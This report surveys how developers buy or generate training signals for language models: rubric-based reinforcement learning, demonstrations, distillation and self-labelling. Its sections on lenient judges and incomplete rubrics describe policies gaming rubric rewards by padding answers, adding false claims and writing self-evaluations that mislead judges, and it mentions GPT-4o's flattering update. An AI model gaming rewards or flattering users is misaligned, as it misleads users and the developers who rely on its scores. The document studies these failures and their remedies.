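### Rubrics for writing and matters of taste

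Several projects from 2026 adapt rubrics to tasks where the qualities of a good answer are harder to list. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses them to save expert effort in judging 1,000-word short stories. An expert evaluator critiques and scores some stories, and a model writes a rubric designed to help a cheaper judge reproduce the scores. The judge and the expert need to agree only on which stories are better than others in the same group, because GRPO and similar methods don't use the absolute level of the scores.

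*Open Rubric System* (2026) goes back to comparing answers when judging subjective qualities. A judge receives two answers and criteria adapted to that pair. If two condolence letters both offer help, for example, the criteria could focus on which offer sounds more sincere. Separate checks enforce any requirements that can be verified objectively.

*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small experiment that trained a four-billion-parameter model on 80% of 402 complex requests, each with about seven criteria curated by experts. On the remaining 81 requests, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, the number of answers that met every criterion rose from 21 to 30, and the answers became a third shorter. The experiment used the same 81 requests to choose the best version of the model, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

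### What developers say they use

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, combined automatic checks with rubrics. Kimi's page for the model gives writing a research report as a typical task without a verifiable reward. For such tasks, K2 compared pairs of its own answers using rubrics for qualities such as clarity and conversational fluency. The cloud computing company DigitalOcean lists additional K2 rules against opening with praise or justifying the answer.

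Moonshot still used preference data. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), the company first trained K2 as a judge using a mix of public and in-house preference datasets. *Kimi K2*, an outside summary of the method, adds that some rubrics came from human annotators and that Moonshot used results from verifiable tasks to keep improving the judge during training.

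*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, for its V4 models, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models on hard-to-verify tasks with rubrics and a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons about an answer before scoring it. The policy, the model being trained, also serves as the reward model, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its judging. DeepSeek says this needs only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations".

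*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar criteria in the reports on Qwen3 and GLM-5. For chat and role-play, GLM-5's developers used criteria such as creativity and consistency over long dialogues. According to the survey, developers often document these practices only partly, so outsiders cannot tell how much human preference data the developers still buy.

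### What a rubric costs

HealthBench's clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, or nearly ten per conversation. If a clinician needs an hour for each rubric, or about six minutes per criterion, 5,000 rubrics would cost between $277,500 and $1.35 million at the earlier price of $55.50 to $270 an hour for medical work. The table compares this with the cost of other options for the same prompts. It assumes that a clinician takes ten minutes to compare two answers and 20 minutes to write a reference answer, and that a model-written rubric costs five cents.

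| Purchase for 5,000 medical prompts | Cost |
|---|---|
| One expert comparison per prompt | $46,250 to $225,000 |
| Expert rubrics | $277,500 to $1.35 million |
| Expert reference answers, with rubrics written by a model | $92,750 to $450,250 |
| Rubrics written by a model alone | $250 |

With rubrics, developers pay for fewer, more expensive documents instead of many quick judgements. On these assumptions, one expert rubric costs as much as six expert comparisons. A developer who buys two comparisons per prompt in each round of training will have spent that much after three rounds. From the fourth round, the rubric is cheaper, because a judge can apply it to every new answer.

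The comparisons can train a reward model that scores answers to other prompts, an advantage this calculation leaves out. A rubric for one patient's question is of little use for another's. The $277,500 would buy 30,000 comparisons, each on a different prompt. Expert rubrics therefore make the most sense when a developer will train on the same prompts many times. Gunjal and colleagues' results suggest that expert reference answers are often a better purchase, at about a third of the price. That cost nearly disappears if a strong model can write good reference answers.

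The judge also costs money. One pass through 5,000 prompts, with 16 answers to each, needs 80,000 judgements. If the judge marks all the criteria in one request, each judgement costs just under a cent, for a total of up to $800. Marking the criteria separately raises the total to about $7,700.

Careful judging can cost much more than training. Viswanathan and colleagues spent 92 hours on eight GPUs scoring answers and about three hours training the policy. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $1,470 for judging and $48 for training. Averaging five scores instead of 25 would reduce the judging cost to $640, but it made the gains on FollowBench less consistent. Even $1,470 is far less than the $130,000 or more that people would charge to label 130,000 pairs.

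### When the judge is too lenient

A lenient judge gives the policy credit for criteria it has not met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured this by comparing several judges with a panel of three leading models from different companies. On medical answers, one small Qwen judge wrongly credited 37.1% of criteria and wrongly denied credit for only 1.0%. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% on medicine and 19.8% on science. The stronger GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited less than 6% in both subjects.

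The researchers then trained a seven-billion-parameter model with either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medicine and from 63% to 75% on science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

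The harm also showed up on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving. Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which is another reason to treat their scores with caution.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, inferred claims the answer never made, or accepted something related to the requirement in place of the requirement itself. For example, a judge might count "let me know if you need anything" as a specific offer of help.

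### When the rubric leaves something out

Even a perfect judge cannot penalise a fault that the rubric does not mention. A letter that reads "Your father is dead. I am taking your Thursday meetings" meets all four criteria in the worked example and scores 1.0, more than either of the other letters. Adding the criterion "the letter is warm" would help, but the score would then depend on the judge's own idea of warmth, including any biases it has.

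Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem even with the stronger judge. On medical prompts, the panel using the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 85.8% of cases. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the starting model's answers in 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

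The rubrics' contents are a likely explanation. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Less than 9% went to verified correctness or to things an answer should avoid. Rubric writers can easily list what a good answer includes, but they can't list every way an answer could be misleading or bloated. Training made the answers much longer and added more false claims.

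The panel consisted of AI models, which may share a preference for shorter answers, and the researchers ran each experiment only once. However, all three models agreed on the direction of the changes. Autorubric's shorter answers suggest that rubric training does not always cause padding.

### Ways to make gaming harder

A stronger judge reduces the loss in quality but costs more to run. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 on medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 on science.

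Developers can also add criteria for what to avoid. In Viswanathan and colleagues' early tests, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. So they added one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight: the answer must address the request directly, leave out unnecessary material and suit the context. Kimi K2's rule against self-justification targets a similar problem. Other researchers have seen models write long evaluations of their own answers that could mislead the judge.

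Models may not be good at writing criteria about common mistakes. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these criteria from their model-written rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that predicting a model's most important mistakes often takes human intuition and expertise. The test may also have missed some of the criteria's benefit, because about three-quarters of HealthBench's own weight rewards answers for including something. A developer with a small budget for experts might do best to have them list what answers should avoid and let a model list what answers should include.

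Other remedies act before or during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before reinforcement learning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out randomly chosen criteria at each step, so the policy never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives a judge known biases, which makes it possible to see when a policy starts to exploit each one and to test ways to detect it.

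Stopping training at the right time also helps, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to choose that time without paying for a panel of judges. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The gap cannot reveal a fault in the rubric itself, because it measures only how well the policy has absorbed the criteria.

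Developers can revise the rubrics as new faults appear. If the policy starts writing two-sentence condolence letters, for example, somebody has to notice and add a criterion. A model can propose changes by comparing recent answers, but developers have to pay an expert again to check them. Under the earlier assumptions, ten more minutes of a clinician's time on each of 5,000 rubrics would cost $46,250 to $225,000, the same as collecting one new comparison per prompt.

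## Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and on stronger models' answers

A developer can avoid collecting comparisons by training a model to copy good answers. A few examples are enough to teach the model the manner of a helpful assistant, and each costs at most a cent or two if a stronger model writes it. But once developers have more than about 1,000 examples, comparisons usually improve the model more than additional examples do. Copying a stronger model also relies on preference labels that someone else paid for.

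### A thousand well-chosen answers

The internet text used to train a model includes many condolence letters. But if a user asks for one, the model might respond with a list of similar requests, because text on web pages often continues that way. If the model can already write the letter, it only needs to learn to answer requests and what tone to use.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) first stated this idea strongly in *LIMA*, as the hypothesis that alignment is superficial. On this view, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which style and format to use with people. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, without comparisons or reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from question-and-answer forums, a how-to site and Reddit stories. The researchers wrote another 200 answers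 themselves, in a uniform style.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with others on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, and 43% with GPT-4. The other models were built on different pretrained models from LIMA's, so the results do not isolate the effect of RLHF. Adding preference training to LIMA itself would have been a more direct test.

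LIMA was weakest where it had few or no training examples. It was trained on 13 responses to harmful requests, and it responded safely to only six of ten test prompts with malicious intent. It had no example conversations, and in six of ten test conversations it stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 example conversations raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. Quantity mattered less than variety and quality. In tests on a smaller model, filtering out poor answers improved results, but using up to 16 times as many forum answers did not.

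### Whether only the style was missing

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, trained one copy of an eight-billion-parameter model on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems with worked solutions. The maths-trained copy solved 46.5% of the test problems and the LIMA-trained copy solved 14.7%. Yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers to the same problems in 84.4% of cases and the maths-trained copy's in 0.24%. A model can therefore get a high win rate for its chatty style even when most of its answers are wrong.

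Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew to thousands. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reports a similar split in a one-billion-parameter model, where minimal fine-tuning taught the form of an answer and reinforcement learning improved the reasoning. These results suggest that a few examples may be enough to teach a model the tone of a condolence letter, but not to make it good at working out which of two pensions suits someone better.

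Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed measuring it by the length of a computer program:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P\,\{\,\mathrm{length}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ is a target score, $\theta$ stands for the pretrained model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use them. The program might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of changes to the weights. The hypothesis is that for many difficult tasks, a short program with access to the model is enough to reach the target score.

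The programs they found were very short. A 4,358-bit program, about the size of a paragraph of text, raised a 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score on school mathematics from less than 30% to 72.2%. The best scores for following instructions required programs of about 1.25 megabytes, compared with terabytes of data for pretraining. The definition is also consistent with the critics' results, because a model may need little information to reach a good score and much more to reach a nearly perfect one.

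However, a short program can take a lot of work to find, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the size of the finished program. A developer might need 50,000 preference labels to discover a change in tone that would fit in a few kilobytes. The experiments also used only tasks with automatic scores, so they do not show how much information good taste requires.

### What copying an answer cannot teach

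Supervised fine-tuning minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is token number $t$ of the example answer, $y_{<t}$ is the part before it, and $L$ is the answer's length. The loss falls as the model gives each token of the example a higher probability.

If the example is the condolence letter that offers to take over the colleague's Thursday meetings, training makes that letter more probable. All other letters together must become less probable, but the loss doesn't distinguish the letter about the stages of grief from one that offers to cook dinner and is just as kind as the example. The letter about grief could become more probable, because it shares many phrases with the example. Training on a comparison that prefers the example would make the letter about grief less probable. The loss also gives every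 token of the example equal weight, so an invented memory of the father counts as much as the offer of help.

Another problem is that the model trains on text it did not write. During training, it predicts each token from the preceding text of an example answer, but in use it predicts from what it has written so far, including its mistakes. Lambert calls this gap exposure bias. One odd phrase takes the model slightly outside its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

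Errors can build up as an answer gets longer. If a model has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each token and never recovers, so that every later token is bad too, a 400-token letter will have about 70 bad tokens on average and an 800-token letter about 250. If the model could recover at once, the averages would be 0.4 and 0.8. Imitation learning theory has a matching result, in which total error can grow with $L^2$ for a learner that only copies and with $L$ for one that receives corrections on its own attempts, where $L$ is the sequence length. Lambert cautions that this is only an analogy for language models, which can recover from many slips.

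### One demonstration for the price of six comparisons

If an average freelancer takes half an hour to write a condolence letter, the developer pays $23.25 at the prices used earlier. Comparing two letters for five minutes costs $3.88, a sixth as much. Five minutes is a cautious assumption, since Liu and colleagues report that labellers for Skywork-Reward-V2 spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair.

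*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites prices that are much closer together, at $0.50 to $1.00 for a written example and $0.67 for a comparison. At today's average rate, a dollar pays for only 77 seconds of writing, so these prices suit one-line answers better than letters.

Demonstrations stay useful longer than preference labels. Developers train a pretrained model on them directly, so, as Lambert explains, demonstrations do not have to match the current policy's typical outputs, whereas preference labels do.

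A demonstration also contains more information than a comparison. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it supplies at most one bit. Learning the exact wording of the short note in the earlier DPO example, which had a log-probability of −42, supplies about 61 bits. Most of those bits distinguish that note from many equally good ones, whereas the single bit from a comparison is about which answer is better.

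Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter did more than 1,000 training runs on models with fewer than ten billion parameters to find out which kind of data a developer should buy. They used between 100 and 20,000 examples and varied the share that were demonstrations. The rest were comparisons, which they used for DPO after supervised fine-tuning. The tasks were summarising, giving helpful answers, following instructions and doing school mathematics.

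Demonstrations alone worked best when there were fewer than 1,000 examples. With larger training sets, the models generally improved as the share of comparisons rose. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations worked as well as training on 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. The table shows what those two training sets would cost if every example concerned a condolence letter.

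| Training set | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 examples, a quarter demonstrations | 1,250 | 3,750 | $43,600 |
| 20,000 examples, three-quarters demonstrations | 15,000 | 5,000 | $368,000 |

DPO applied directly to a pretrained model, without demonstrations, did poorly, especially in mathematics, where the model often gave an answer without any steps. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations first largely fixed this. GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpful answers, so those results depend partly on that model's preferences. Still, this is direct evidence against replacing comparisons with more human-written answers, because the comparisons were both cheaper and more useful once the model had learned the basic form.

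### Making comparisons out of demonstrations

A demonstration can generate comparisons without a labeller if the developer assumes that it is better than anything the model writes. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, used this assumption to teach a model one person's style from fewer than ten examples. Their method, DITTO, works as follows:

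1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the person's examples.
2. Have the model write several answers to the same prompts.
3. Form pairs in which the person's example beats the model's answer. Add a few in which a later version of the model beats an earlier one.
4. Train on these pairs with DPO, then return to step 2 with new answers.

Sixteen people tested DITTO on emails. Each supplied four example emails, and could edit GPT-4 drafts to make them. They later compared new emails without knowing which method had produced them. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, supervised fine-tuning won 55.5%, and GPT-4 won 46.9% when participants wrote their own prompts for it. In a separate test scored by GPT-4, generating all the answers at the start, instead of generating fresh ones in step 4, reduced DITTO's win rate from 70.1% to 57.3%.

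Shaikh and colleagues also found that DITTO needed roughly one demonstration for every ten comparisons a person would otherwise have had to supply. At the prices above, one $23.25 demonstration would replace $38.80 of comparisons. Editing a draft should cost less than writing a demonstration from scratch.

DITTO assumes that a person's demonstration is better than the model's own output. That assumption suits personal style, because the person's writing is the target, but it is less safe for general quality. Once the model writes a better condolence letter than the freelancer did, every new pair trains it to prefer the worse letter.

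Other methods, known as inverse reinforcement learning, learn a reward from the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents this as an alternative to comparisons. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes a recent version called RARO, in which one model plays two roles. As a writer, it answers a prompt. As a critic, it sees its answer beside an expert's and has to pick out the expert's, or declare a tie if the two are equally good. Reinforcement learning rewards the critic for being right and the writer for fooling it, with a smaller reward for ties.

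Cai and colleagues tested RARO on poetry, using GPT-5 to compare a seven-billion-parameter model's poems with human experts' poems on the same prompts. The model won 25.0% of comparisons after RARO and 5.9% after supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. Repeated DPO with the expert's poem always labelled the winner reached 5.1%, so turning the demonstrations into preference pairs did not help here. RARO did better than both, but it needs a full reinforcement learning loop.

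### Letting a stronger model write the answers

Most developers no longer pay people to write ordinary demonstrations. Lambert says that stronger models now write better answers than most people can at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. Training sets have grown as a result, from about ten million tokens in Alpaca, an early model-written set from 2023, to about 500 million in the more recent Tülu 3 set. Paying the average freelancer to write 500 million tokens of 300-word letters would cost about $29 million.

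*Unnatural Instructions* (2022) put the price of a model-written example at one or two cents, compared with at least 50 cents for a human-written one. By early 2025, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter were paying $0.0023 for each worked maths solution from GPT-4o. At that price, 50,000 solutions cost $115.

In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human-labelled preference data with model-made data bought for the same amount. They assumed that each human-labelled pair cost $1.30. For the model-made data, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote the prompt and two answers, and a larger model chose the better answer, at one to two cents per pair. They trained three pretrained models of seven or eight billion parameters on one kind of data or the other, using supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers and then DPO. The comparison therefore measures the combined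 effect of model-written answers and AI labels.

At every budget up to $1,000, the model-made data did at least as well as any of the human sources. Most of the gain came from the first few hundred dollars. Human comparisons barely helped at those budgets, because $1,000 bought only 769 of them. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models became more helpful than they ever did with model-made data. On summaries, human data did not match model-made data at any budget. An AI judge scored all these results. On a small sample, it agreed with two of the researchers about as often as they agreed with each other.

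### Scoring the student's own words

Ordinary distillation has the weakness of all copying, since the student trains on the teacher's text and then has to continue its own. On-policy distillation reverses the roles. The student writes the answer, and the teacher supplies a probability for each token the student wrote. Lambert gives the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y \sim \pi}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

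where $\pi$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. This has the same form as the KL penalty in RLHF, but with the teacher in place of the reference model, so it pulls the student towards a better model.

In practice, developers can run this as reinforcement learning with a separate advantage for each token:

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Suppose the student writes the word "stages" in an answer about grief, giving it a probability of 20% where the teacher gives 2%. The advantage is −2.3, and training discourages the word. If the student writes "Thursday" with a probability of 10% where the teacher gives 40%, the advantage is 1.4. After the student makes a mistake, the teacher's probabilities show how to continue, so the student can learn to recover.

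A single step of this method takes almost as much compute as one in reinforcement learning with a reward model. The student still has to generate the answer, which is the slow part, and a large teacher has to process it. But the method may need fewer answers, because the teacher scores every token. A 400-token letter gets 400 scores instead of the single score a reward model would give it. Unlike GRPO, the method also doesn't need a group of answers to the same prompt.

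The teacher has to expose its token probabilities and usually has to divide text into the same tokens as the student, which rules out many commercial models. Lambert lists four leading models that used new forms of teacher-student distillation: Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, Zhipu AI's GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For MiMo and DeepSeek, separate teams could train specialist models, which then served as teachers for one general model. In other versions, a model acts as its own teacher.

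### Variety and forgetting

The choice of loss also affects how varied a model's answers are. Suppose half of a teacher's condolence letters mention God. A student trained to copy a large sample of them learns to write both kinds, because its loss is very high if it almost never writes the religious kind. On-policy distillation scores only the letters the student writes. A student that wrote only the secular half would have a loss of 0.69, because the teacher might have written any of those letters. The loss is still lowest when the student writes both kinds, but the pressure to do so is weaker.

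RLHF can narrow the range further. With $\beta$ at 0.1, if labellers on average slightly preferred the other letters, by 0.3 points of reward, the share of religious letters would fall from half to about 5%. Copying is therefore safer when a developer wants to preserve several good kinds of answer, provided the examples include them all. This comparison assumes that each method reaches the optimum of its objective, and real training stops short of that.

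Training on a small set of answers can also damage an ability that the model already has. When Banerjee and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B to summarise forum posts, the share of comparisons in which it beat the reference summaries fell from 41% to 20% after 230 human-labelled examples (about $300). The model needed about 6,000 examples ($7,800) to return to its starting level. The other two models could hardly summarise at the start and showed no such drop. Each run combined supervised fine-tuning with DPO, so the experiment does not show which stage caused the drop. Reinforcement learning can cause forgetting too. Lanchantin and colleagues' chat training made their model worse at mathematics.

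### Paying for preferences at second hand

A stronger model writes tactful letters partly because its developer trained it on preferences. Anyone who trains another model on those letters gets the benefit for the price of generating them. Distillation spreads the cost of preference data over many models but doesn't eliminate it. The leading developers have no better outside model to copy. According to Lambert, they often train a large model for internal use and distil it into smaller ones. They still need another source of preferences for the large model.

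Models trained to copy a teacher's answers also tend to stop improving near the teacher's level. In Banerjee and colleagues' tests of helpfulness, the benefit of model-made data levelled off well before spending reached $1,000, and one model got worse with more data. They attribute the limit to the quality of the data, which came from one small writer model and one judge. In principle, preference pairs can help a model get past such a limit. Geng and colleagues, for example, improved a model with pairs written by weaker models.

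The teacher's faults are harder to notice than its limits. If a developer had collected training answers from GPT-4o during its flattering update in April 2025, supervised fine-tuning would have made flattery more probable, and on-policy distillation would have rewarded it word by word, with nothing in the data to mark it as a fault. Lambert recommends using several teachers, adding human data and filtering strictly, mainly to stop models from losing diversity as they train on model-written text. Filtering would remove flattery only if the filter could detect it, and the developer would need people to judge some of the answers to check that.

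## Training signals that a model generates for itself

A pretrained model can label its own training data well enough to replace several thousand human comparisons, if it learned the relevant preference during pretraining. In the strongest experiment, an assistant trained on a model's own labels scored as well on average as one trained on human labels. These methods remove the cost of human labels, but someone still has to specify what the labels should measure. They also tend to amplify the model's existing errors and habits.

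### A model that grades its own answers

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used one model both to write answers and to grade them. They fine-tuned a pretrained 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. They made the grading examples by having the model grade answers that people had already ranked, and kept the gradings that agreed with the human ranking.

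The model then trained itself in rounds:

1. A separate chat model writes new prompts.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. It grades each answer from 0 to 5 three times, and the researchers take the average.
4. The answers with the highest and lowest grades become a preference pair, unless their grades are equal. DPO trains the model on these pairs.

The improved model writes and grades the answers in the next round. The table shows its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, how often its grades put two answers in the same order as people did, and the average length of its answers.

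| Training so far | Win rate | Agreement with people | Answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | – | 65.1% | – |
| Plus grading examples | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| Plus 3,964 self-labelled pairs | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| Plus 6,942 more | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

Human labels for the 10,906 pairs would have cost about $11,000 to $109,000, at $1 to $10 each. The method still needed human data to start, including 3,200 human-written answers that would cost $74,400 at the earlier price of $23.25 for a condolence letter. Human rankings also improved the judge more than self-training did. The grading examples raised its agreement with people by 13.6 points, and the two rounds of self-training added 3.0.

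Part of the higher win rate probably comes from longer answers. They more than doubled in length, and the version of AlpacaEval 2 that Yuan and colleagues used did not correct for this. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind test on 50 prompts, but people can favour long answers too.

### Why self-grading should stop helping

The win rate rose by about five points in each of the two rounds, so it had not levelled off when the experiment ended. Yuan and colleagues still expect it to level off. One reason is that the judge improves more slowly than the writer. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most methods of this type focus on improving the answers and neglect the judge.

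Better answers are also harder to rank. Suppose the model writes four good condolence letters, and their average grades over three gradings are 4.67, 4.67, 4.67 and 5. The top letter leads by one point in one grading, which could easily be chance. Training on a pair made of that letter and one of the others teaches the model little, and later rounds will contain more such pairs as the model's answers improve.

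Some researchers have tried to improve the judge by having the model also evaluate its own judgements. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes this approach but reports that existing self-rewarding methods still do poorly in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues saw the same weakness. On a ten-point benchmark, their model gained 0.5 points over the fine-tuned starting model in writing, role-play and the humanities, but only 0.24 in mathematics, code and reasoning. They concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

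### Playing against human demonstrations

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) needs example answers but no grades. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) have the model write its own answer to each prompt, then train it to prefer the example answer. They use essentially the DPO loss, with the previous version of the model as the reference. The new version writes the rejected answers for the next round.

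If each round reaches its optimum, the probability $p_{t+1}$ that the next version gives an answer is

$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p_t$ is the current version's probability, $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the probability among the examples, and $\lambda$ limits the size of each step. Suppose 60% of the example condolence letters offer practical help, but only 20% of the model's letters do. With $\lambda$ at 2, the model's share rises to 38%, 49% and 55% in three rounds. The gains shrink as the model approaches the examples, and they stop at 60%.

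Over four rounds, a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The gains shrank over time, with 2.7 points in the first round, 1.3 in the second, and about 1.0 in the last two together. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they provide little evidence about open-ended answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the training examples limit how good the model can become. Those examples were dialogues written by an OpenAI model, so the method was partly distillation from a stronger teacher.

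### Searching for labels that fit together

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) uses neither grades nor example answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and search for a set of true-or-false labels that the pretrained model finds coherent. The score for a set of labelled claims $D$ is

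$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big) \;-\; \mathcal{I}(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ is its label. The first term measures mutual predictability, which is how well the model can predict each label from all the other labelled claims. The second term, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The number $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

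Suppose a developer has two pairs of condolence letters. One pair contrasts a warm letter with a cold one, and the other contrasts a specific offer of help with a vague one. The developer writes a claim for each order of each pair, which gives four claims. The table shows three possible sets of labels, with invented probabilities and $\alpha$ set to 1.

| Letters labelled better | Probability of each label, given the others | Predictability | Contradictions | Score |
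|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and specific | 90% | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| Warm and vague | 40% | −3.67 | 0 | −3.67 |
| All four claims true | 95% | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The first set scores best because its labels all follow the same standard for a good letter. Labels are easiest to predict when every claim is marked true, and only the penalty for contradictions prevents that result. When Wen and colleagues removed the penalty on a dataset of ordinary user requests, the search nearly always ended up giving every claim the same label.

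Even 1,000 claims have 2<sup>1000</sup> possible sets of labels, so the algorithm searches step by step. It begins with eight random labels, then repeats the following:

1. Pick a claim, usually one with a logical connection to a claim that already has a label.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions by trying the consistent options and keeping the best.
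4. Keep the change if the score rises by $\Delta$. If it falls, keep the change with probability $e^{\Delta/T}$.

The temperature $T$ declines during the search. It starts at 10, where the algorithm accepts a change that lowers the score by 1 about 90% of the time. After 2,500 steps, $T$ is about 1.1 and the algorithm accepts such a change 42% of the time. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor starting point. The search usually takes two to four steps per claim.

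Wen and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary requests, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. After training on its own labels for about 2,000 pairs, the model agreed with the majority of four human raters on 68.0% of test pairs. Training on one human label per pair gave 65.5%, and those labels would cost $2,000 to $20,000. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave 65.2%.

### An assistant trained on 5,000 self-labelled pairs

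Wen and colleagues then applied the method to Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's leading models in 2025. The pretrained version of the model, which had received no preference training, labeled 5,000 pairs of answers using the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B".

The pairs were too long to fit into one prompt, so the researchers changed the search. After the model had labelled every pair, the researchers divided the pairs into groups, trained a copy of the model on all but one group, and used the copy to relabel the group left out. When labels contradicted each other, they kept the one in which the model was most confident. They repeated this for every group over several rounds, which favours labels that the model can predict from the other labels.

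The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They then used each reward model to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and general instructions. They compared the assistants by using Claude 4 Opus's production reward model to score each one's answers to prompts from the benchmark RewardBench.

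The two assistants had about the same average score. The one trained on self-generated labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also improved about 2.5 times as fast as the other on the two chat categories.

The reward models themselves give a less favourable picture. Wen and colleagues measured how often each chose the better answer on RewardBench:

- With 5,000 self-labelled pairs, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model averaged 79%, compared with 69% for one based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku.
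- Using 5,000 self-labelled pairs gave Sonnet a 6% advantage over using 512 human labels.
- With 5,000 human labels, Sonnet did better than with 5,000 of its own. On the two hardest sets of pairs, one from chat and one from mathematics, it reached 66%, while most of the other reward models were close to guessing.

Human labels therefore contained information about difficult chat comparisons that the model could not supply. They still did not produce a better assistant, which fits the earlier evidence that a reward model's accuracy poorly predicts the quality of the policy it trains. The scoring may also have missed a difference between the two assistants, because a related Anthropic model scored them and people did not compare them.

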